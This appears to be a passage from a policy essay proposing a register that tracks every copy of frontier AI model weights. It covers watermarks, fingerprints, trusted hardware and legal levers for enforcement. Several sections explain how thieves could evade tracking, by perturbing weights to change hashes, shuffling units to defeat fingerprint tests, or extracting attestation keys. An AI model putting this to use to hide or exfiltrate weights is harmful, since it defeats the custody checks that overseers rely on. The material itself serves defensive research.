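A register of weights would have to match each copy to an organisation and give investigators a way to tell copies apart.

### Models, copies and custodians

The simplest register would list each frontier model with its developer, its size and perhaps its safety test results. Officials would learn which models exist, but not which organisations have the weights or how many do, just as a list of bond issues doesn't identify the bondholders.

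Even that line could mislead if it used the model's commercial name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that DeepSeek has offered deepseek-chat since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind that name more than once. The paper examined nine companies that sell access to their models and found that none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering customers was the one in the safety documents. A register would therefore have to identify a fixed version of the weights rather than a product.

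To trace custody, the register also needs to list each copy with its custodian. An inspector who had only the custodians' names would know that a cloud company had the weights, but not how many copies to look for or at which sites. A list of the copies' serial numbers would not be enough either, because the inspector would not know whom to question.

### What an entry would contain

Each copy would have its own entry with seven fields.

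| Field | What it would record |
|---|---|
| Copy identifier | A serial number, the exact version of the model, and the codes that help identify the file |
| Custodian | The organisation that controls the machines storing or running the copy |
| Site | The building and the group of machines |
| Key holder | Whoever can decrypt the copy, if it is encrypted |
| Date received | When the copy arrived, and which earlier copy it came from |
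| Onward transfers | Every further copy made from this one, with its recipient and date |
| Destruction | The date, the method and the person who signed for it |

When the developer, the cloud company and the data centre's landlord are separate firms, the register needs a rule for whom to name in the custodian field. It could name any organisation whose staff could produce a usable copy of the weights if they tried. This would exclude a landlord who supplies only the building and electricity, but would usually include a cloud company whose engineers administer the machines. If the file is encrypted, the key holder field shows whether the cloud company can decrypt what it stores.

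Destruction is the hardest field to check, because nobody can prove that no copy remains. A signed entry at least makes a particular person answerable if the copy turns up later. Who may read the entries and what should happen to a custodian who leaves one out are separate problems.

Investigators of AI incidents already use some of these records. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes how an investigator with full access can preserve evidence, including by signing the weights, saving snapshots and recording which model came from which. Most of what this register would have to follow is custody across organisational boundaries, which the paper lists as a gap in current practice.

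### Memory, backups and altered versions

A host that serves a popular model may have hundreds of copies in the memory of its chips, and each disappears when the machine restarts. Separate entries for these would swamp the register. A single entry for the stored file, with a list of the machines that may load it, would be more practical. That entry would cover the copies in those machines' memory. Loading the model anywhere else, or saving it from memory to a disk, would require a new entry.

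The host should still log every load automatically. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list the contents of memory among the evidence that disappears fastest and note that operators rarely preserve it.

A backup needs its own entry because it survives when the custodian deletes the main copy. Storage systems often make backups on a schedule, so a host may have copies that nobody decided to make. When weights are split into several files, the register should count a complete set as one copy, wherever the files are. Otherwise a custodian could put half of the weights in each of two buildings and register neither half.

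Altered versions are harder to record. A model that has been quantized or fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of examples) usually keeps most of the original's abilities, so it should get a new entry that links to the original's. Engineers sometimes store fine-tuning as an adapter, a small separate file of adjustments. An adapter is useless without the original weights, so it could be exempt until someone merges it into them. Developers also save many snapshots during training, and the late ones should be registered too because they may be nearly as capable as the finished model. A distilled model contains none of the original's weights, so it would not count as a copy.

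### Identifying a file by its hash

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whatever the file's size, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different code. An inspector can therefore confirm that a terabyte file on a host's disk is the registered version by comparing its hash with the one in the register.

The same sensitivity makes hashes nearly useless against a thief, who can change one weight slightly and get a file whose hash matches nothing on the register. Ordinary engineering, such as quantization, also changes the hash, so a quantized copy won't match the original's entry. Quantizing the same model twice may not produce the same file.

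*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantized weights, and could assess 198. None recorded everything an outsider would need to reproduce the quantized file from the original. In a trial on four of them, the published details were not enough to reproduce any of the 4-bit files. The missing details included a setting in the compiler, the program that turns source code into software. After supplying what was missing, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another.

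A register could cover authorised quantized versions by requiring the custodian to record the full recipe for each one. An inspector could then repeat the quantization and compare hashes, but a thief who quantized stolen weights would not supply a recipe.

### Watermarks that differ from copy to copy

A weight watermark is a hidden mark that the developer puts into the weights. If each recipient's copy has a different mark, the developer can read the mark in a leaked copy and look up who received that copy. The different marks also give the copies different hashes, so the developer can immediately identify an unaltered leaked copy by its hash.

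*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) tests a way to give each copy of a model its own code that takes little compute. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The developer chooses sixteen secret phrases. When a prompt begins with one of them, a slight adjustment to the weights makes the router pick one of four designated experts, and the choice of expert gives one position of the code. With sixteen positions and four options for each, there are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible codes. The developer trains all 64 adjustments once, then adds a different set of sixteen, one for each phrase, to each copy.

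Liu and colleagues identified every unaltered copy when they had access to the weights, even with 10,000 recipients. They could also read the code of a running model from its text answers to 128 prompts, and recovered 234 of 240 codes in full this way. A developer could use this method on a suspicious online service without seizing its computers.

They then attacked the marked copies in several ways.

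| What the thief does | What the developer can still read |
|---|---|
| Quantizes the marked weights to 4 bits | The whole code from the weights; at least 84 percent of it from the model's answers |
| Fine-tunes the model for 300 steps | At least 98 percent of the code |
| Removes the least-used quarter of the experts | 69 to 77 percent by watching the router; the whole code from the weights |
| Averages the weights of several recipients' copies | The identity of every contributor, for up to 20 copies among 100 recipients or 5 among 10,000 |

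These results are good against a careless customer but are weaker evidence about a determined thief. The fine-tuning used 600 examples, two per step, while a well-funded thief could use millions. The largest model had about 30 billion weights, a small fraction of the number in a frontier model. Liu and colleagues also assume that the thief cannot afford large-scale distillation, which is reasonable for a small firm but not for a state.

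After marking, the models kept an average of 96.9 percent of their original accuracy on four sets of test questions, but one model lost 7.4 percentage points in reading comprehension. A developer competing for first place on public benchmarks might object to much smaller losses.

One advantage of a closed model is that it has few recipients. With four marked copies, the developer could choose codes that differ at all sixteen positions, so a handful of readable positions would be enough to tell the copies apart.

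Other watermarks identify a model but don't distinguish its copies. *PathMark* (2026), which also uses the choice of experts, reports that about 90 percent of its mark was readable after the removal of a quarter of the less active units in part of the network. Another kind of watermark is stored in the weights but appears as a statistical pattern in the text the model writes. In *MarkTune* (2025), a test that wrongly flags 1 percent of unmarked text caught 96 percent of marked text from the unaltered model. This fell to 75 percent after quantization to 8 bits and to 58 percent after merging, in which an engineer combines the weights of two or more models to get the abilities of each.

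A thief might remove such a mark by accident. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) warns that merging models for ordinary reasons can erase a text watermark, and proposes a training method that makes the mark more durable.

Even a perfectly preserved mark identifies only which copy leaked, not who leaked it. The developer makes every marked copy, so one of its employees could steal a host's copy before delivery, and the leaked file would carry the host's mark. The register should therefore also record who prepared each copy and when the developer deleted its duplicate.

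### Inferring descent from the weights

A fingerprint is a pattern that training leaves in a model. Nobody has to insert it, so it works for models already in circulation. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of fingerprints and watermarks, cautions that fingerprints generally support only probabilistic conclusions, whereas a watermark can be checked with a secret key.

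One fingerprint comes from a model's random starting weights. The units within a layer have no natural order, so the best matches between the units of unrelated models fall in random positions. If two models began with the same weights, each unit in a layer of one will most resemble the unit in the same position in the other. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a statistical test and tried it on 21 models. The test correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of these models had been trained further on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train the original.

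A thief can defeat this version of the test by shuffling the units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that still works after shuffling. It also worked after they retrained individual parts of the model from scratch. Both tests classify a distilled model as unrelated to the original.

Fingerprinting methods vary greatly in accuracy. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares six methods on 56 models, including fine-tuned, quantized and merged ones. Two methods that compare weights missed 6 to 8 percent of the related pairs. Three that compare internal activity found every related pair but also flagged 71 to 100 percent of the unrelated ones, which would make them useless as evidence. The paper's new method measures how much each layer changes the model's internal state as it processes 200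 secret inputs. It correctly classified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated ones.

Even with a perfect score on 672 pairs, the false alarm rate could be as high as about 0.4 percent, which would mean about four false alarms in a search of a thousand models. An investigator should therefore treat a match as a reason to look further. The method is practical for a register because each fingerprint takes up less than a third of a megabyte and officials could store it without having the weights.

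A fingerprint can show that a renamed and quantized file came from a registered model, but not which copy it came from, because every copy of a model has the same fingerprint. Identifying the copy requires a watermark or some other evidence.

### What identified the source of the miqu leak

In late January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and someone posted a link to it on 4chan the same day. Users soon suspected that it came from Mistral because, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, it used Mistral's prompt format, performed unusually well, and had a name that might have been short for "Mistral quantized".

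Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He said the file was a quantized and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2.

Mensch did not say that the watermark led Mistral to the customer. The watermark may have been unique to that customer, or it may equally have been the same in every copy, in which case it would have confirmed only that the model was Mistral's. Mistral could also have identified the customer because the employee confessed, or because it had given that quantized version to only one customer. Mensch also said that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", so a list of recipients may not have been much help without other evidence.

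In a later fingerprinting test, Zhu and colleagues compared miqu with Llama 2 and got a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number their software could represent. A p-value is the probability of a match at least this close if the models were unrelated, so this one leaves no real doubt that miqu descends from Llama 2. But Mensch had already named Llama 2 as the starting point, and anyone could download it, so the test gave no information about which customer leaked the file.

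Knowing the source did not help Mistral recover the model. By the time Mensch spoke, another user had converted the file to an unquantized version, which would have had a different hash. Mensch did not ask for the original to be removed, and only commented that the poster "might consider attribution". In *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion on the model's page, one user promised to share the file through BitTorrent and another to upload it again if it disappeared.

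### Keys released only to approved machines

The closest equivalent to immobilising bonds in a depository's vault would be to keep every stored copy of the weights encrypted and release the key only to approved machines at registered sites. The log of key releases would serve as the depository's books.

This depends on a trusted execution environment, a part of a chip that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, explain that such hardware can hide the data and also produce a certificate of which program it ran. A signed statement of this kind is called an attestation. A release of the key would go as follows:

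1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the host, but keeps the key.
2. The host starts approved software in the protected part of its chips.
3. The chip computes a hash of that software and signs it with a private key that only the chip has.
4. The developer's server checks the signature and the hash, and looks up the machine on the register.
5. If everything matches, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected software can read, and logs the release.

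The host can then run the model without its staff seeing the unencrypted weights. A stray backup of the encrypted file matters much less, so the register can mainly record which machines have received the key. To end a host's custody, the developer stops releasing keys to it, and the approved software erases the old key when the machine shuts down.

An attestation covers what a chip is running but not necessarily where it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes chips that prove their location by answering signals from servers at known places. If the answer comes back within two milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. But someone who extracts the chip's private key can fake its location by answering from a different machine.

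Parts of this system are on sale. Nvidia offers protected execution on its data-centre chips, and cloud companies rent them out. It is much less certain that this protection would withstand a skilled attacker with access to the building. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips were secure against well-resourced states, and they expected most of the methods in their survey to need years of development. In October 2025 an attack called TEE.fail extracted secret keys, including some used for attestation, from up-to-date server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the machine, which a host always has. OPAQUE's custody standard, which relies on approved hardware, is still an early design.

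A developer could reasonably use this hardware today to stop a host's curious employee from copying the weights. The developer would be unwise to rely on it against a dishonest host or a government that can send engineers into the data centre.

### One model at three hosts

Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and places copies with two cloud companies, Host A and Host B, and a national laboratory, Host C. The developer keeps an unmarked master, copy 0, and puts a different watermark in each copy it sends out.

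On 1 June Host B moves the model from a data centre in Ohio to one in Oregon. If it simply sent its own file, the copies in both places would have the same mark. Instead, the developer issues a new copy with a new mark to the Oregon site, and Host B signs for the destruction of the Ohio copy two days later. A transfer agent does much the same when it cancels a bond certificate and issues another. The register now reads:

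| Copy | Custodian | Site | Key holder | Received | Made from | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer | California | Developer | 1 March | Training | |
| 1 | Host A | Virginia | Developer | 10 March | Copy 0 | |
| 2 | Host B | Ohio | Host B | 12 March | Copy 0 | 3 June |
| 3 | Host C | New Mexico | Host C | 2 April | Copy 0 | |
| 4 | Host B | Oregon | Host B | 1 June | Copy 0 | |

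Between 1 and 3 June, Host B had two working copies, and the register correctly shows both. A bond never has two valid certificates during a sale, but a host can't safely delete a model before checking that the replacement works.

### Counting the copies

Inspectors of nuclear plants have a standard method for checking such records. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear material, compares what a plant should have with what its inspectors can measure:

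material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

For example, a plant that starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 15 should have 105. If the measured stock is 104.9 kilograms, 0.1 kilograms is unaccounted for. Measurement error may explain a difference of that size, but a larger one calls for an investigation. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb.

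Inspectors could do the same sum for the model. At the end of April there were four copies. Since then the developer has issued one and Host B has reported destroying one, so there should be four on 30 June. The inspectors visit every site, compare the hashes with the register and find five, because Host B deleted its main file in Ohio but forgot the overnight backup.

copies unaccounted for = 4 + 1 − 1 − 5 = −1

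The count is useful because a forgotten copy may be the easiest for a thief to take. Host B destroys the backup on 5 July and corrects its entry.

But the method was designed for a substance that nobody can copy. If an engineer at Host A had copied the weights to a portable drive in May, the inspectors would still have found five copies at the registered sites.

Chips are more like plutonium in this respect, since a stolen chip leaves an empty slot. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips in data centres and install cameras to see that none leave. Operators would also account for how they used the chips, to show that too few hours were left for a large forbidden training run. This accounting would be a weaker check on stolen weights, because a one-terabyte model can run on about thirteen H100s, and an operator could hide that much work far more easily than a training run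 on many thousands of chips.

### After a copy leaks

In September someone posts a renamed, quantized model on a forum. Its hash matches nothing on the register. A fingerprint shows that it came from the developer's model, so the copy could have come from the developer or any of the three hosts. If 150 people at each organisation had access to the weights, any of 600 people may have leaked them, or an outsider may have broken in.

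The developer then reads the watermark, which belongs to copy 2. The investigators can now concentrate on Host B's Ohio site between 12 March, when the copy arrived, and 5 July, when the backup was destroyed. They can request access logs for particular machines over those four months, and the list of likely insiders may fall to a few dozen. They also have to check the developer's staff who prepared copy 2. If an outside hacker took the file, the thief won't be on the list, but the investigators will still know which network to examine.

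Without a readable mark, the investigators would again have four organisations to consider. They might also suspect that the model was copied from the developer's unmarked master, although a thief who had erased a mark would leave the same evidence. If the thief had never posted the model or sold access to it, there would be no file to examine and probably no investigation.

The register cannot show who has the model now. Anyone who downloaded it from the forum has a working copy that the register doesn't list, and there may be many such people. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts downloads of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at more than 3 million a month. Every download of the September leak would carry the same watermark, so if a criminal group later used the model, investigators could trace its copy back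 to Ohio but not how it got from the forum to the group.

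## What could compel developers and hosts to register

Issuers registered their bonds after 1982 to keep tax benefits worth far more to them than the bearer form. An equally costly penalty might not be enough to make AI developers and hosts register every copy of their weights.

A developer could break a registration rule by refusing to take part, which officials would notice, or by leaving a copy off the list it files, which they might never notice. In 1982 Congress only had to worry about open refusal, because anyone who handled a bond could see whether it was in bearer form, and investors in municipal bonds normally wanted a lawyer's opinion that the interest was tax-exempt before they bought. People who use a model through an API, by contrast, can't see how many copies of it exist.

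The chance of discovery matters as much as the size of the penalty. Suppose a developer must spend $2 million a year to keep track of every copy, and the fine for an unregistered copy is $20 million. If inspectors would find the copy half the time, the expected fine is $10 million and the developer has good reason to comply. If they would find it one time in fifty, the expected fine is $400,000, and a developer that cared only about money would leave the copy unregistered.

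### What present law requires

Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI, the EU has a code of practice, and a bill in Congress would add a federal review of models before release.

| | Security for weights | Reports of stolen weights | Record of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developer publishes its own practices and follows them | Within 15 days, if someone dies or is injured | No |
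| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same as California | Within 72 hours, on the same condition | No |
| Illinois's act, from 2027 | Same as California, plus a yearly outside audit, both from 2028 | Within 72 hours, on the same condition | No |
| EU code of practice | Specific measures | Within five days, for a serious breach | Yes, inside the company |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | None reported | None reported | None reported |

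The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, set the pattern for the other two states. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A model trained with fewer operations falls outside the law, however capable it is. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders, but they can choose the protections themselves.

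Developers have to report a theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and used it for research, the developer would not have to tell the state.

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter rule. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists unauthorised access to the weights, and their escape, among the incidents a developer would have had to report. Mondaq adds that the event needed only to suggest that the model could cause critical harm. In March 2026 the governor signed amendments that replaced this definition with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Companies that only host other developers' models are exempt. The amendments also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from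 $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, enacted in July 2026, has the same limit on reporting. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the three states' rules are now a national standard in practice, because frontier developers operate in all of them. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its own framework. If the framework promised a complete list of copies, the outside auditor could ask to see it, but a developer that made no such promise would not violate its framework by lacking a list.

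Illinois and New York will each have a register from January 2027, but the registers will list companies, not copies of models. In Illinois, a large developer will have to file a statement with its business names, offices, major owners and contacts before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. It must renew the statement every year and whenever ownership of a model changes. Sending a copy to a cloud host doesn't change who owns the model, so the developer wouldn't have to report it.

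The Illinois agency could try to require a list of copies in this filing, since the statute says the statement must contain "all the information required by the Agency". Developers would probably reply that the legislature went on to list the contents and did not include copies. New York's regulator has broad power to make rules but could face the same objection. Davis Wright Tremaine also warns that the New York and California laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge, under a presidential order against burdensome state regulation of AI.

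The penalty for not filing in Illinois is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. A federal bill summarised in Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would fine developers at least $1 million a day for avoiding a government testing programme. At the minimum rate, a year of those fines would equal 73 percent of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million.

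The European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a custody record. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to account for every stored copy of their unreleased weights in a secure internal registry of devices and locations, or to achieve the same result another way. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires all of these developers to have adequate cybersecurity, and the Commission can request documents and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The registry stays inside the company, so an investigator would have to know which developer to ask, but its existence weakens any claim that keeping such a list is impractical.

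Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 18 September 2026. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes a duty in the bill to give the National Security Agency full access to powerful models before release, so that it can test whether they help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The tests would show what a model can do, but not who has it. The bill will lapse in January unless the current Congress passes it.

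Other federal proposals concern security. One would have the NSA write guidance that includes procedures for protecting weights, according to PYMNTS. Another would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine the measures that protect weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### The export-control letter of June 2026

Export controls have come closer than any of these laws to requiring developers to get permission before transferring weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a classification for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Developers would have needed a licence to send such weights to many countries. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so the classification never had practical effect.

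On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the company needed a licence to export or transfer the models, or to give access to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The government was reportedly worried about a way around the safeguards that would let users find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and switched both models off for everyone.

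The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce often sends such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but had never used one this broadly. Just Security expected the letter, which was not yet public, to rest on powers over weapons of mass destruction.

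The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited two other powers. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second a poor fit, because the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality and did not explain what military intelligence use it was meant to prevent.

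Lawyers also doubted that using a model through an API is an export, since the user never receives the weights. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power. The government's best reply is that a rival can train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with working out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. That is also possible, but the export rules do not treat it as a release of the source code.

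Mills calls the June letter the first US export control on model weights, but Mayer Brown reads it as targeting the models themselves and access to them. The distinction matters for a register because, according to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone the weights probably does count as releasing technology. A licensing rule for copies sent abroad would therefore have a firmer legal basis than the letter.

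On 26 June Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a group of trusted organisations from the restrictions on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. A customer with employees in Canada had already sued, so a judge may still consider the legal question. But Commerce had kept Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks without involving a judge. The episode shows how quickly a large American company will obey an order that threatens its sales, but Commerce didn't have to find any hidden copies.

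An executive order issued ten days before the letter had set up a voluntary system for government review of frontier models and ruled out mandatory licensing. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, pointed out that the administration had still not published the framework or said which models it covers. Developers can hardly plan around a sanction if they cannot read its terms. The 1982 statute worked partly because any issuer could calculate the penalty in advance.

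### Tax deductions

Congress could copy the 1982 statute and deny tax deductions to developers with unregistered weights. A profitable developer that spent $8 billion a year on computing would not openly refuse to register, because it would lose a deduction worth $1.68 billion at the 21 percent corporate rate.

But a developer without taxable profit would lose little at first, and a foreign one without American operations would lose nothing. National laboratories don't pay income tax. An excise tax, which doesn't depend on profit, would work better on companies that are growing fast and losing money. If Congress set it at 1 percent of the training cost for each unregistered copy each year, the developer of a model that cost $500 million to train would owe $5 million a year per copy.

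Neither tax would reveal a copy that the company had left off its list. Penalties also have to allow for honest mistakes. A host that forgets to list an overnight backup should not lose the deduction for its whole data centre. This problem did not arise in 1982, because cities did not issue bearer bonds by accident.

US law on foreign bank accounts is a better template here, because officials can't easily see foreign accounts or copies of weights. Someone who by mistake fails to report an account faces a penalty of around $10,000, but someone who deliberately conceals it can lose half the balance. A weight register could similarly forgive a host that reported a forgotten backup and reserve the severe penalties for concealment.

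Employees could make unlisted copies more likely to be discovered. California and Illinois protect certain employees who report violations of their frontier AI laws, and the IRS pays informants 15 to 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases. However, Illinois protects only developers' employees who are responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer at a cloud company who noticed an unlisted copy would have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

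### Government contracts

A federal agency could refuse to buy from any company that did not register its weights. It could do much of this through contract terms, and could require subcontractors to register too. Congress is already considering a similar use of purchasing power against foreign AI. MeriTalk describes a bill that would stop agencies from using AI from companies such as China's DeepSeek without special approval.

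This would put more pressure on hosts than on developers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were worth up to $200 million each, which a developer with billions of dollars in commercial revenue could give up. Just Security mentions that the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, but the company was still offering new frontier models to other customers in June.

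Contract terms would not affect a company that sells nothing to the government, but they would still be a sensible way to start, because the agencies could test the register on copies they run themselves, like the one at Los Alamos.

### Liability protection

A legislature could also offer developers a new benefit instead of taking away an existing one. In February 2026 an Illinois senator introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate bill from the one the state enacted. It would protect a developer from liability for critical harms caused by its model if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A similar law could make a complete custody record another condition of that protection.

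This approach would spare officials from having to find an unlisted copy in advance. If one leaked and someone used it to cause a disaster, the victims' lawyers would have a strong reason to trace it, and the developer would lose its protection when it needed it most. A watermark in the leaked copy might be enough to prove that the developer's list was incomplete.

The value of such a liability shield is hard to estimate. It would be worth about $10 million a year to a developer that faces a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $10 billion judgment, but much less to a small company that such a judgment would bankrupt. The shield would also leave some victims of registered models without compensation. A narrower rule could leave ordinary liability unchanged and make a custodian automatically liable for harm done with a copy that it had failed to register. Hosts could then expect their insurers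 to ask whether their copies were registered.

### Export licences

The Commerce Department could let registered developers send weights to approved foreign sites without applying each time, and require everyone else to apply for each transfer. Export rules also apply to foreign employees in the United States, so an unregistered developer might need licences for many of its own engineers too. The burden would be heavy for any company with an international staff or data centres abroad.

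Export licensing would also produce part of the register, since an application has to name the recipient. But licensing would miss copies that stay in the United States and are handled only by American staff. A developer could avoid most of the licensing burden by keeping all its weights in the United States and serving foreign customers through an API, if courts agree that remote use is not an export.

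Commerce would first need a clear public rule. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category in the export regulations for newly controlled items without a permanent classification. The regulations exempt widely published software, so a developer might escape control by releasing its model to everyone.

### Computing capacity as the coupon

A government could try to enforce registration through the companies that supply computing power, because holders of weights need chips to run them, much as holders of bearer bonds needed a paying agent to collect interest.

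*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using this dependence to enforce regulation of frontier AI. A government would let a company accumulate many advanced chips only if the company accepted oversight. Belfield argues that the supply chain is unusually easy to control because many of its steps have only one to three companies each. By comparison, each type of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

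For a weight register, the rule could work through cloud contracts. Any customer renting more than a certain number of chips would have to declare which frontier models it planned to run and give their register entries. The host would check the file's hash against the register where it could, or keep the signed declaration if the weights were encrypted. A host that failed to ask would be liable, so hosts would have much the same role as the lawyers who checked municipal bonds.

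A lawful developer that could not rent or buy chips for a year would probably fall behind the frontier. But a government might hesitate to do that much damage to a leading national company over a missing register entry, and the company would know that. The threat of a smaller restriction, such as a temporary bar on new chip purchases, would be more believable. Google would be harder to pressure than most developers because it designs its own chips and runs them in its own data centres.

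Parts of such a system are already before Congress. On 26 June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act. According to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), Chinese companies that cannot buy restricted American chips can rent them from an American cloud provider. The bill would make providers verify who their users are and report misuse (House Select Committee on China, 2026). That would help an investigator who had already linked a theft to a customer, but identity checks don't reveal which model the customer is running.

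The Chip Security Act would require exporters to report credible information that a chip had been diverted or was no longer where it should be, according to Rep. Huizenga's office. If Congress passed the act, the United States could have better records of where its exported chips are than of where its frontier models are.

The comparison with a coupon weakens as models need less hardware to run. The one-terabyte model that needed thirteen H100 chips would fit on seven if it were quantized to half a byte per weight. Nvidia's later B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so two could hold the quantized version. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory for about $10,000, and two of those could also hold the model, though they would run it slowly. No government could require everyone who owns that much equipment to declare it.

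A thief who wants to run thousands of copies at once still needs a data centre. Suppose a server with eight chips can run 100 AI agents. Running 10,000 agents would take 800 chips, which at $3 per chip per hour would cost about $21 million a year. If better chips and software let each server run four times as many agents, the same operation would need only 200 chips and cost about $5.3 million a year. A rule that applied only to operations with at least 500 chips would no longer cover it. Officials would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would bring in more ordinary businesses.

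Belfield accepts that the approach would be less useful if algorithms improved or training were spread over many sites. The problem is worse for stolen weights, because the thief skips training, the most expensive stage.

Control over computing is therefore much better at making lawful developers and hosts register than at stopping thieves. It could also deter a company that wanted to build a large business on stolen weights using rented chips. The rule would not affect a foreign state with its own data centres, or a terrorist group that wanted the answer to one dangerous question and might need only a few hours on a small machine to get it.

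### The First Amendment objection

Any American register would also have to survive the argument that weights are speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that make people get permission before they publish. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his program's source code. A federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code.

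Weights are a harder case than source code. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody reads a trillion numbers that way. The Bernstein panel relied on this use of source code and did not decide whether code that only a computer can read has the same protection. But researchers publish weights as part of their scientific work, and other researchers study them. The customer suing over the June letter has raised a related argument, that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from some sanctions.

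Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether the First Amendment covers model weights, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. This seems prudent, since a court could strike down the whole system if the government wrongly assumed that weights weren't covered.

The standard protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for approving films. The censor must decide within a short, fixed period. To block a film, the censor must go to court and prove that it is unprotected, and any delay before the court rules must be brief. For weights, an agency might have fourteen days to object to a transfer. If it did nothing, the transfer could go ahead, and to block it for longer, the agency would have to persuade a judge. The June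 letter instead took effect at once and left it to others to sue.

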